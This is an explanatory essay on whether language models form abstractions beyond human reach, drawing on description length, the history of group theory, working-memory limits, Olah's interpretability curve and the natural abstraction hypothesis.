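# Do language models abstract beyond human capacity, and how could we tell?

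## What abstraction and compression mean

An abstraction is a representation that leaves out detail so that it applies to many cases. The number three, for example, leaves out whether the three things are sheep or days. The word also refers to the act of forming such a representation. Mathematics consists largely of abstractions built on earlier ones, so it is a natural place to study how far the ability to abstract can go.

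Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they start out with human abstractions. Researchers disagree about whether they go beyond them. Some expect models to form concepts that describe the world more compactly than human concepts do, and that a person could grasp only with great effort or not at all. Others hold that models reuse human concepts and get their results from more memory, wider knowledge and longer search. Both sides use the words "abstraction", "compression" and "beyond human", each of which can mean several things.

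### One concept in place of many arguments

Raising any of the six numbers from 1 to 6 to the sixth power and dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. For example, 2 to the sixth power is 64, which is nine sevens plus 1. A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one that leaves it unmoved, and four reflections. Performing any one of them eight times returns the square to its starting position. Three cards can be rearranged in six ways, and repeating any one of these rearrangements six times restores the original order.

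A patient person could check each of these facts case by case. For a deck of 52 cards that would be hopeless. The concept of a group supplies one proof for all of them. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements, under four conditions, which MacTutor's *The abstract group concept*, a page of a mathematics history archive at St Andrews, lists as follows:

- Closure: combining two elements gives an element of the set.
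- Associativity: (ab)c equals a(bc).
- Identity: some element e changes nothing, so that ea = ae = a.
- Inverses: every a has a partner that combines with it to give e.

In any group with n elements, repeatedly combining an element a with itself must eventually repeat a result, because the group is finite. Cancelling with inverses then shows that the sequence returns to e. If it first does so after k steps, then e, a, a², …, aᵏ⁻¹ are k different elements. If some element g is left over, then g, ga, ga², …, gaᵏ⁻¹ are k more. None of these is in the first batch, because any overlap would cancel to put g there too. Each remaining element gives another batch of k in the same way, until every element is in a batch. So k divides n, and since aᵏ = e, it follows that aⁿ = e.

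This argument doesn't depend on numbers, squares or cards, because the definition of a group describes only how elements combine, not what they are. Once someone has checked that a new structure meets the four conditions, they can apply this result and every other theorem about groups without proving them again.

Mathematicians took a long time to reach the abstract definition of a group. They had formulas for solving polynomial equations up to the fourth degree but could not find one for the fifth. *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) recounts how this failure turned attention from the solutions to the ways of permuting them. Évariste Galois wrote down a definition of a group in 1832, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave an equivalent one in 1845. Both covered only permutations, for which closure is enough. Arthur Cayley attempted an abstract definition in 1854. According to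 MacTutor's *The development of group theory*, he realised that matrices and quaternions (an extension of the complex numbers) also formed groups, but his papers had little impact at the time. Leopold Kronecker came to similar conditions from number theory in 1870 without connecting them to the earlier work, and Heinrich Weber made the connection in 1882. Undergraduates now learn the definition in an afternoon. A concept can be quite easy to learn even if it was very hard to find, and arguments about what lies "beyond" human abstraction go wrong when they confuse these two kinds of difficulty.

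### Counting the cost in bits

Conceptual compression means shortening the description of many facts or arguments by introducing a concept they share. We can measure how much shorter the description becomes using description length, which is the number of symbols or bits needed to state something in a fixed language, counting the definitions used.

The standard theory here is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states its basic idea: any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data, so one can measure how much a learner has learned by how far it can compress. In its simplest version, the two-part code, one picks the hypothesis H that makes this sum smallest:

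L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length in bits of the concept or rule H. L(D | H) is the length in bits of the data D once the receiver has H.

A string of 1,000 alternating binary digits, 0101 and so on, takes 1,000 bits to write out in full. Suppose the sender and receiver share a language with 32 instructions, so that each instruction takes 5 bits, and they write every whole number in 10 bits, which is enough for numbers up to 1,023. The sender can then describe the string with the instruction "repeat" (5 bits), the number of repetitions, 500 (10 bits), the length of the pattern, 2 (10 bits), and the pattern itself, 01 (2 bits). This rule takes 27 bits. The sender also uses 10 bits to give the number of exceptions, here zero, which brings the total to 37 bits.

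If a few digits are flipped, the sender needs another 10 bits for each exception, to give its position. Ten exceptions bring the total to 137 bits, still far fewer than the 1,000 needed to write out the digits. The total is 997 bits at 96 exceptions and 1,007 at 97, at which point writing out the digits is shorter. A more efficient way of listing the positions moves the break-even point to nearly 400 exceptions. With 500 exceptions scattered at random, the rule fits no better than a coin toss, and no way of listing them helps. The rule also saves nothing on short data, since its 37 bits are more than the 30 needed to write out 30 digits.

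Data can be compressed even when its regularity is not exact. Grünwald considers a sequence of 10,000 digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. The usual code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p, so each 0 takes about a third of a bit, each 1 takes about 2.3 bits, and the whole sequence takes roughly 7,200 bits. A polynomial of high enough degree will pass through any set of points exactly, leaving no errors to record, but this doesn't shorten the total description because its coefficients take as much room as the points did.

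The same calculation applies to groups. Suppose an argument takes 100 lines in each subject where it comes up, while the general version takes 140 lines once, including definitions, plus 20 lines per subject to check the four conditions. The general version is longer for one subject (160 lines against 100) but shorter for two or more (180 against 200 for two). These totals leave out the work of finding the concept. Aenugu includes it, and argues that looking for a new abstraction is worthwhile when the expected effort of discovering it, plus the effort of solving the problem with it, is less than the effort of continuing without it. If it takes more effort on the first problem, reuse on later problems can make up the difference.

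### The shortest description, and why nobody can compute it

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program, in a general-purpose programming language, that prints the sequence and then halts. Switching from one such language to another changes this length by at most a constant, however long the data, as Grünwald explains. But when the data are short, that constant can outweigh all other differences in length. To compare a person's concept with a machine's, one therefore has to fix the language beforehand and count each side's definitions toward its total length.

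A deeper obstacle is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all sequences in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a sequence exists because there are too few short programs to produce every sequence. The second program would be short, perhaps ten thousand bits, yet it would print a sequence that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

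A short description proves that the data have structure, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they have none. The digits of π look patternless to someone who doesn't know where they come from, yet a small program generates them. In practice, researchers can only compare known descriptions, so one that is shorter than the best human description may still not be the shortest possible.

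### Lossless and lossy compression

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, lets the receiver recover the original exactly. Lossy compression permanently discards some of the information. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a photograph that would take about 25 megabytes as raw pixels but takes 3 as a JPEG, because the format discards colour variation that human eyes barely register. Which information is safe to discard depends on who will look at the image and why.

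The two-part code is lossless because the exceptions correct whatever the rule got wrong. The rule alone is lossy, and so is an abstraction. For example, nobody could tell from the structure of the eight-element group above alone that it came from a square.

Conklin goes further and argues that a lossy format has to abstract, because once incidental detail is gone, things that work alike end up close together. That seems too strong, since JPEG compression discards detail without forming anything like the concept of a face. Abstraction requires dropping detail, but what remains also has to apply to new cases.

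### How a language model learns

Conklin writes mainly about language models. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from those before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. A token that the model gave a probability of one half takes 1 bit to encode, and a token it gave one chance in 1,024 takes 10 bits. The total over a text is L(D | H), where H is the trained model.

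The other term, L(H), is harder to measure for a neural network because the weights must first be rounded to some precision. *Does Compression Imply Generalization? (2026)* notes that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two terms. Researchers can avoid this problem with a prequential code, which never transmits the weights. Instead, the receiver trains an identical model on the data received so far and uses it to decode the next piece. A model trained on trillions of words has no room to store them all verbatim, so it must keep what helps prediction and lose much of the rest. It is a separate question whether good compression amounts to intelligence, as a popular slogan claims.

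After this stage, developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often score the attempts. The model usually writes a chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A score that depends only on the answer doesn't directly reward the model for keeping that text readable.

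### What a Lean proof is

Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, makes such automatic scoring possible for mathematics. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a small example, a proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof consists of two commands, called tactics. One establishes that a ≤ c, and the other uses the fact that anything at most c is also at most c + 1. Lean turns these commands into a single formal object, the proof term. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step of the term follows from the rules, without using the commands.

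*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics (2026)* explains that Lean's kernel certifies the formal statement exactly as written. Lean also records any step the author assumed without proof. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians had in mind.

Most serious work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that volunteers maintain. In July 2026 it held 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (Yuan, 2026). Its theorems about groups show how much description length depends on the language. A textbook proves a theorem for groups written with multiplication and adds "similarly for addition". *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean needs a separate theorem for the additive version.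 Mathlib therefore uses a program to generate the duplicates, which make the library longer without adding new mathematics.

### The human limits

Any claim that a machine abstracts beyond human capacity requires some idea of the limits of human abstraction. The tightest limit is working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports George Miller's estimate that working memory holds seven items, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan's later revision to about four. It also reports that items fade within 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Psychologists still disagree about whether the limit is a fixed number of slots or a shared resource that leaves less for each item as more are added. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* stresses that measured capacity varies in either case.

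The important point for abstraction is what counts as one item. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan kept people from silently rehearsing a list of words. The participants recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a pair they had learned well beforehand, so they could hold twice as many words when the words were paired. Aenugu calculates how much grouping helps in a search. A person who can compare only four things at a time can sort 10,000 concepts into groups of four, then group those groups, and so on, for seven levels. Finding the right concept then takes at most 28 looks, compared with up to 10,000 in an unsorted list.

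The next constraint is time. A person must learn everything from well under a million hours of experience (Griffiths, 2020, *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*). Someone who read eight hours a day for seventy years, at 250 words a minute, would read about three billion words. GPT-3, a 2020 model, trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths equates to over 5,000 years of continuous speech.

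People also cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, as engineers can with a model's weights. A concept spreads between people only if one person can express it in words, symbols or pictures and another can reconstruct it from them. The concepts in textbooks are short and teachable partly because others would not have been passed on.

Aenugu argues that tedium and a small memory push people to invent compact concepts, while a machine without these limits can simply keep searching. On this view, removing the limits won't necessarily produce better abstractions, and may remove a reason to form them. The evidence is well-known episodes in the history of mathematics, which are consistent with this account but don't establish it. Aenugu concedes, for example, that it remains unproven that boredom causes people to invent such concepts.

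### Four ways to go beyond human abstraction

An abstraction is superhuman if it exceeds the best human one in some stated respect. At least four respects matter, and success in one implies little about the others. Capacity alone isn't one of them. A pocket calculator abstracts nothing, yet it holds more digits than anyone can keep in mind and multiplies them without error, using rules that people devised.

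Depth is the number of layers of definitions or lemmas, each built on the last. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary place notation to show how layers shorten expressions. It starts with tally marks, then adds a symbol for ten ones, a symbol for ten tens, and so on. With six kinds of symbol, no number below a million needs more than 54 symbols. The number 999,999 has a wrapped length of 54, which is its length in the named symbols, and an unwrapped length of 999,999, which is its length when every name is expanded into tallies. But great depth doesn't require difficult ideas. Anyone could define a thousand powers of ten, each from the one before, and a child could follow, whereas Li and colleagues found only 84 layers in the network of definitions and theorems in Mathlib.

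Breadth is the number of separate fields whose concepts are used together. No one alive could solve a crossword with clues in forty languages, even though each answer is an ordinary dictionary word. A proof that used one standard lemma from each of a dozen specialities would also be broad, and a dozen specialists could check it together.

Compactness means having a short description length. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 replaces them all, and a pupil can learn it in a minute. A machine might well find a formula shorter than any that people know, and that formula might be just as easy to teach.

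That leaves reach, meaning whether a person could learn and use the concept, given time and teaching. Size alone can put something out of reach. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which computers can solve from any position in at most 20 moves by consulting a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human methods take around 50 moves and fit in a short booklet. Nobody could memorise the table, but it also contains hardly anything to understand, and the abstractions are in the booklet.

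A better candidate would be something like a diagnostic rule that weighs thirty measurements, each of which changes the significance of all the others. It could be shallow, belong to a single field and fit on one page. A doctor could work through it with a pencil but never learn to think about patients in its terms, because no part of it means anything alone and the whole is too big for working memory. If the rule also proved useful and matched no concept in medicine, it would be an alien abstraction, which is a useful concept that a model has and that has no human counterpart.

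Strange behavior by itself is poor evidence that a system has an abstraction beyond human capacity. Go experts have described some AI play as alien, but Griffiths offers an explanation that doesn't require such an abstraction. Human players break a game into subgoals because they can't calculate far enough ahead to do without them. A program with enough computation can choose a move for a slight advantage many steps later, so there may be no idea behind the move for an expert to find.

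## The view that models form abstractions beyond human reach

Odd behaviour can come from calculation alone, as in Go, so people who expect alien abstractions argue mainly from how models learn and what researchers find inside them. According to Synthesis AI's *AI Safety III*, much of the discussion goes back to a curve that Chris Olah sketched in 2017. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, works on interpretability, in which researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its parts. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), presents and explains the curve, and Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate.

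### Olah's curve

The curve plots how easily people can understand a model against how capable the model is. It starts high, with simple models such as linear regression. A linear regression might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another, and it is easy to see what each number does. Larger models are harder to follow, and the curve drops into what Synthesis AI calls the valley of confused abstractions. According to Olah, these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on rough substitutes. With more capacity they form the proper concepts, and the curve rises to a peak near human-level performance, where the concepts are crisp and people recognise them. Beyond the peak it falls again because the concepts, though still crisp, become "increasingly alien".

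The evidence in 2019 came from image classifiers, networks that label the main object in a photograph. Olah had found one called InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker network. Even AlexNet was partly interpretable. Synthesis AI recounts how Zeiler and Fergus looked for the parts of photographs that most strongly activated each of its units, the simple components that make up a network. Units in the first layer responded to edges and colour gradients, and those in the second to circles and arcs. Units in the fourth and fifth layers responded to dogs, water, and the eyes of birds and reptiles, though the eye units also responded to some things that weren't eyes.

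This evidence supports the rising stretch of the curve, but it comes from only two networks doing one narrow task. It doesn't test the final fall, which Olah offered as a hypothesis. The curve also implies that a unit that responds to no recognisable kind of thing could belong to a model that hasn't yet learned the human concept, or to one that has learned a better concept. Telling which requires checking how well the model performs with that unit.

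A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, would sit on the curve. Olah had not examined the program and called his answer speculation. He thought it must have abstractions that human players neither have nor anticipate, but added that the same was true of ordinary image classifiers until one spent a long time with them. Studying those classifiers had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. On the downward slope, he expected concepts that would be "extremely useful if you can internalize them" but would take more and more effort to understand, though he named no point at which understanding them becomes impossible.

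Hubinger thought the final fall might depend on the observer, and that a person with AI assistance might not see one. Olah also imagined translating a whole network into computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. No programmer knows all of the kernel, but a programmer can understand any part of it. A model could likewise be too big for one person to know, even if people could understand every part.

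### What familiar-looking features show

Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, reviewed evhub's post about a year later and doubted the evidence even for the rising stretch. When researchers search a wide enough range of possible images for the one that activates a unit most, they get something bizarre and unrecognizable, even if the unit responds to photographs of dogs and so seems to represent the concept of a dog. Filan concluded that people didn't really understand what these units represented, and that it is hard to reason confidently about a network's concepts without knowing how the network constructs them.

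Olah's team has worked out how some units are built. Synthesis AI describes one that responds to dogs' heads facing either way by combining units for left-facing heads with units for right-facing ones. The team also found units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. English has no everyday word for that pattern, but one sentence is enough to explain it. Filan knew of this work but didn't expect it to scale, because it involved inspecting all the weights and neurons by hand.

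Filan also pointed out that Go players had changed their views on corner sequences by watching strong programs play, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned any new Go by looking inside one. Nobody even seemed to know whether the programs contained the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out satisfactorily. Perhaps there was nothing new to find, or researchers hadn't tried hard enough or lacked the tools. So the lack of results is poor evidence against alien abstractions, but it also gives little support to Olah's hope that people could learn them with effort.

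Researchers' failure to read a network does not show that its concepts are strange. As Filan noted, people easily understand one another's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from a brain's wiring.

### The argument from capacity

Observations from inside models leave the matter open, so much of the case rests on general arguments about learning. One of them goes as follows:

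1. A model has too few weights to store its training data word for word.
2. It predicts the data well anyway, so it must have found regularities that many cases share.
3. It fits far more data than any person ever sees, so some of those regularities are ones that people have missed.
4. Therefore it has useful abstractions that no person has.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, gave a version of this argument in an interview on the Radical Blog. He said that GPT-4 knows much more than any person, although it has about one trillion connections and a brain has about 100 trillion. His intuition was that such models see "all sorts of analogies that people have never seen".

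A rough calculation shows how much a language model has to compress what it learns. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on about two tokens of text for each. Someone who reads three billion words in a lifetime has more than 30,000 brain connections for each word, though most of those connections serve sight, movement and other functions.

The third step is the weak one. A model needs regularities, but they can be ones that people have already described, and the text it learns from is full of these. A model that recovers the concepts of chemistry from chemistry textbooks saves a lot of space without discovering anything new.

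A shortage of room can also lead a network to use one unit for several unrelated things. This is common, and a unit that responds to dogs' faces may also respond to brown leather sofas. Such a unit could easily be mistaken for an alien concept that covers both. According to Synthesis AI, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network in 2023 to rewrite the activity of a tiny language model as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features had plain meanings, such as strings of DNA letters or Hebrew script, though no single unit in the model matched them. At least some of what had looked strange was therefore a mixture of familiar concepts.

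### The argument from breadth

Finding a pattern that two fields share requires knowledge of both. Language models train on text from nearly every field, and no person reads that widely, so models should find patterns that people miss.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take this idea furthest in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music (chords that seem about to close a phrase and then go elsewhere), an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. A person might call all of these broken expectations, but the model could be grouping them by a more exact property for which people have no concept.

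Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A network represents both as lists of numbers, and any two such lists can be averaged to give a midpoint. They accept that this midpoint matters only if the model uses it, for instance if pushing the model's activity towards it changes the output consistently. They offer both cases as illustrations of what researchers might find.

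Even a real pattern of this kind might be easy to teach. Pierucci and colleagues cite Artiles and colleagues, who describe an "alien space of science" of coherent research directions that existing research communities would be unlikely to think of. Scientists could understand such a direction once someone had written it down. The argument from breadth gives good reason to think models will find things people would probably have missed. Showing that people couldn't learn them would require a pattern that makes no sense when explained one field at a time.

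### The argument from optimisation

The scores used in training usually don't depend on whether a person could follow the model's computation. So if a concept that people can't understand works better than any they can, training will tend to produce it. This argument is strongest for reinforcement learning. Predicting human text favors human concepts, but a model rewarded for correct proofs or working programs benefits from any concept that helps it produce them.

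In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Hinton explained how one might build a bird detector by hand. Some units would look for edges, others would combine edges into possible beaks and eyes, and others would combine those into heads. He then pointed out that he had made up the beak and the head, and that there might be much better features. Pierucci and colleagues make the point more formally. Mathematicians have proved that networks can approximate very broad classes of functions as closely as one likes, and those theorems require properties such as continuity but don't require that people can understand the result.

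This shows that training permits concepts people can't follow, but whether such concepts ever work better is disputed. Reinforcement learning also usually starts from a model already full of human concepts and changes it in small steps, so it may mostly refine those concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago, notes that a model must spend computation to develop new concepts and may need more to use them. For example, nobody would calculate a cannonball's path from quantum mechanics, because it would take too much computation. But a new concept can save more computation than it uses if it applies to many problems, as with groups.

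Even ordinary text prediction rewards some distinctions that people don't make. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a forum post, points out that the word "tree" can be any of four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it, while an oak and a family tree share the same tokens. A model has to handle this mismatch between tokens and meanings, which human readers never face, but anyone can quickly understand the resulting distinctions.

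### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues add an argument from set theory. Every yes-or-no distinction among the possible states of a network's units corresponds to a subset of those states, the ones for which the answer is yes. People describe distinctions in words, formulas or code, which are all finite strings of symbols, and one could in principle number all such strings 1, 2, 3 and so on. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem shows that no numbered list can include every subset, so some distinctions have no finite description.

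Real networks have finitely many states, because computers store numbers to limited precision. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states, which form 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets, a number with 309 digits. A person could describe any of these subsets by listing its members, but for a large network the list would be too long to be useful. Pierucci and colleagues say that most of the subsets are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

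However, the argument shows very little about models. A trained model's weights are a finite description of everything it computes, so every distinction it makes also has a finite description. The same counting would apply to the states of a brain or a jar of gas. Some of a model's distinctions may still have no description short enough for a person to grasp, but counting subsets can't show that such distinctions exist.

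### Human concepts keep changing

Another argument comes from the history of ideas. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that high-level concepts have repeatedly changed their boundaries, and even their identities, through inquiry. Today's concepts will probably change too. If better ones exist, a learner with more data and computation might find them before people do.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect models to form abstractions beyond human reach. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and human needs and brains favour one of them. Some concepts may work better than ours for hard scientific questions. And the world's basic structure may be very different from our picture of it, in which case a more accurate model would have to move away from that picture.

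The essay applies these reasons more strongly to some subjects than to others. A system that already recognises dogs well may have no better features to use than the ones people use. Physics is different because our concepts there have changed greatly since the ancient Greeks, while our concept of a dog has not. The essay also predicts new concepts in activities that people haven't yet thought about, just as nobody needed the concept of a pawn before chess. This seems right, and it means that image classifiers, which supplied the early evidence for the curve, are among the least likely places to find an alien abstraction.

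History also supports the opposing view, since people made all of these revisions and students now learn them, as they learn the definition of a group. But the historical record would look much the same even if some concepts were beyond human reach, because a concept that nobody could learn would not appear in it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the opposing conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They define an "alien concept" as one that matters to a machine's computation and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. A concept with no human counterpart isn't necessarily alien in this sense, since people might still learn it. The strong form of the principle holds that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class, given enough time,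 good explanations and aids to memory. The weak form holds that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the class or argue for either form.

They compare the principle with the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison doesn't tell us much about whether people can understand a model's abstractions, because a person might simulate a model step by step without understanding the whole, like the doctor with the thirty-measurement rule.

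### Concepts may not lie on one line

A model's concepts might differ from people's from the start and never pass through a human-like stage. Describing a concept takes many bits of information, so there could be a vast number of concepts about as useful as the human ones and quite unlike them. Olah's curve, which has a single axis for capability, suggests instead that models pass through human-like concepts on their way from worse ones to better ones.

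Synthesis AI calls the single axis "a very leaky abstraction", because models already surpass people in some areas and fail at many tasks that people do well. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also argues against a linear picture of AI progress. It takes up Susan Schneider's idea of savant systems, which exceed people in a few areas and fall far below them in others. If a third of a model's concepts were worse than ours, a third similar and a third better, the model would be hard to understand whatever its overall ability.

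The usual reply is that the world largely determines which concepts are useful. Trees, for example, form such an obvious cluster that any attentive learner would notice them, and the natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this idea. The reply works less well for betrayal, which depends on how human minds work, although a model that has to predict people would need something close to that concept.

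Comparing networks with young children could help test whether networks have odd concepts only because they lack data or capacity. If that is the reason, children, who have also seen little, should have similarly odd concepts. If the concepts of networks and children differ in kind at a similar level of ability, there is more than one way to reach that level.

If the objection is right, it undermines the claim that the curve has a peak, and the hope that models will be easiest to understand when they are about as capable as people. It also weakens a common argument for the strong view, because if models and people can't be placed on a single line, a model that outperforms people may have different concepts from theirs without having deeper ones.

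### Who holds versions of the view now

In 2025 and 2026 many writers called AI alien, but they often meant something weaker than concepts beyond human reach. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence and isn't directly comparable to it. He says that smarter machines work on higher-level concepts, and that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. That resembles the falling stretch of Olah's curve, but Pachocki doesn't claim that people couldn't learn the concepts. In Noema's *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, Tobias Rees says that AI systems form abstractions, though abstraction is "not quite the same" for them as for people.

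Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that humans and machines form different concepts and that people need new words for machine concepts. They expect people to be able to learn at least some of these concepts, and cite a study in which chess grandmasters did. Lacking a word is also weak evidence of lacking the concept. Russian speakers must use separate words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers, who call both blue, can still see the difference.

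The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have alien contents, meaning that their internal states or outputs could be about things that human thoughts and words are not about. The metasemantics, or whatever gives those states their meaning, could also be alien. Even so, they conclude that people could find ways to communicate with such systems. If they are right, a concept with no human counterpart can still be within human reach.

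Pierucci and colleagues hold the strongest version of this view. They propose that a model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, so that even a model that reported everything it could about its internal state might be unable to translate them. They acknowledge that interpretability research has so far recovered almost exclusively distinctions that people already know. They compare this to the puzzle, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why a vast universe has shown no sign of alien life.

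Proponents of this view reply that researchers have mostly looked for abstractions they could already name. A common method is to train a probe, a small program that detects a property in a network's activity, but someone must first choose the property and label examples of it. Methods that need no labels only partly avoid this problem, because researchers tend to judge the results by whether people can name them. This is a fair criticism of the evidence against alien abstractions, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

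### What the view predicts

Both sides can expect models to outperform people, connect distant fields and contain features that nobody has named yet. If the strong view is right, some features should still get weak or conflicting explanations after careful study, even though they recur across many prompts and change the model's output in a specific way when researchers alter them. Proponents of the rival view expect fewer such features to remain as tools improve, because the features will turn out to be human concepts, mixtures of them or noise.

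The strong view also predicts that once models pass human performance in a field, further gains will make them harder to explain, even with the same tools and a network of the same size. Size has to stay the same because a bigger network takes more work to explain in any case. The effect should be clearer in mathematics or physics than in recognising animals. If the curve is right, and if machine intelligence is starting to exceed human intelligence "in transformative ways", as Pachocki claims, the final fall should already be starting in some fields.

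The views differ most sharply over what people can be taught. If models only recombine human concepts, an able student should be able to learn any concept a model uses by starting from familiar ones, though it might take years. If the strong view is right, even able students with good teachers will be unable to learn some concepts that continue to improve the model's results. Failing to teach a concept would be weak evidence for the strong view, since the teaching might have been poor, but success would show that the concept was within human reach.

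## The view that models recombine human concepts

Researchers who doubt that models have concepts beyond human reach have three different reasons for thinking that models only recombine human ones:

- Inheritance: models learn from human language, which already contains abstractions that people have refined over many generations.
- Convergence: the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so any capable learner will arrive at roughly the ones people have.
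- A missing ability: models search well with the concepts they have, but don't form new ones while working on a problem.

Someone could accept any one of these without the others. Convergence and the missing ability are in tension, because if the world leads every capable learner to the same concepts, a model should be able to form a concept nobody taught it.

### Abstractions that come with the language

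Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that a vocabulary is a stock of "prediscovered abstractions". Their example is words for exact numbers, which few people could invent but children learn easily along with the rest of their language. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live in a society that counts. Words also shorten descriptions and combine into new ones. "Cousin" replaces "child of a parent's brother or sister", and people who know the word can then form "second cousin".

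A language model has to predict text about recipes, illnesses, lawsuits and chemical reactions. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a powerful enough learner does this by recovering the structure that produced the text, which is the world as people perceive and describe it. Experiments offer some support. People learn a category more easily when it has a name, even when their experience of it is otherwise the same. Image networks represent pictures much more like people do when they also learn from language. The most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. Lupyan and colleagues predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and reasoning about other minds.

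Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give the argument a mathematical form. They assume that hidden concepts, such as topic and mood, generate each text. Each concept has a limited number of values, and c₁, c₂ and so on stand for the possible combinations of values. Two topics and two moods, for instance, give four combinations. Under certain conditions, a model that has learned to predict the next token perfectly must represent a text x approximately as

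f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the network computes for the text x, and p(c₁ | x) is the probability of the first combination given that text. A and b are fixed, so each number in the list is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities plus a constant. One condition is that the text leaves little doubt about which concepts produced it. The result would help explain why a simple weighted sum of a network's activity can often detect a property such as whether the text is in French.

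However, Liu and colleagues assume that people can interpret the concepts behind the text, and the algebra does not depend on that assumption. Text also contains weather records and gene sequences, which may reflect patterns that no writer noticed. If so, the same theorem implies that a perfect predictor would represent those patterns too.

A model's initial concepts are largely inherited from people, but that doesn't limit what it can learn with further training. People also inherit most of their concepts through language, and a few go on to invent new ones.

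### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The convergence argument doesn't depend on language. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters for predicting things far away from it.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
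3. A wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the machine requires only the gear's angle of rotation. *The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence*, a forum post that discusses this example, adds that an astronomer can treat a star as a single point with a mass. That summary works for one planet's orbit and for every other distant object.

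The first claim could be true without the second. The world might allow short summaries, and machines might all find them, while people use different ones because of the senses and history they happen to have. The hypothesis counts against alien abstractions only if people use the same summaries as machines.

Which concepts a learner forms also depends on what it has observed and on its priors, the assumptions it starts with. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first forms a concept of blue, the difference comes from the cameras and hardly counts against the hypothesis. One commenter on the forum post gives a similar example. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they moved somewhere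 snowy. The commenter also thinks that, for a very wide range of priors, enough data will outweigh the differences between them.

The same commenter expects most unfamiliar AI concepts to be like snow, new to people but usable by them. The commenter makes an exception for machines with enough hardware to handle abstractions "which literally can't fit in a human brain", and so concedes the strong view's main claim for large enough machines, without saying how large they would have to be.

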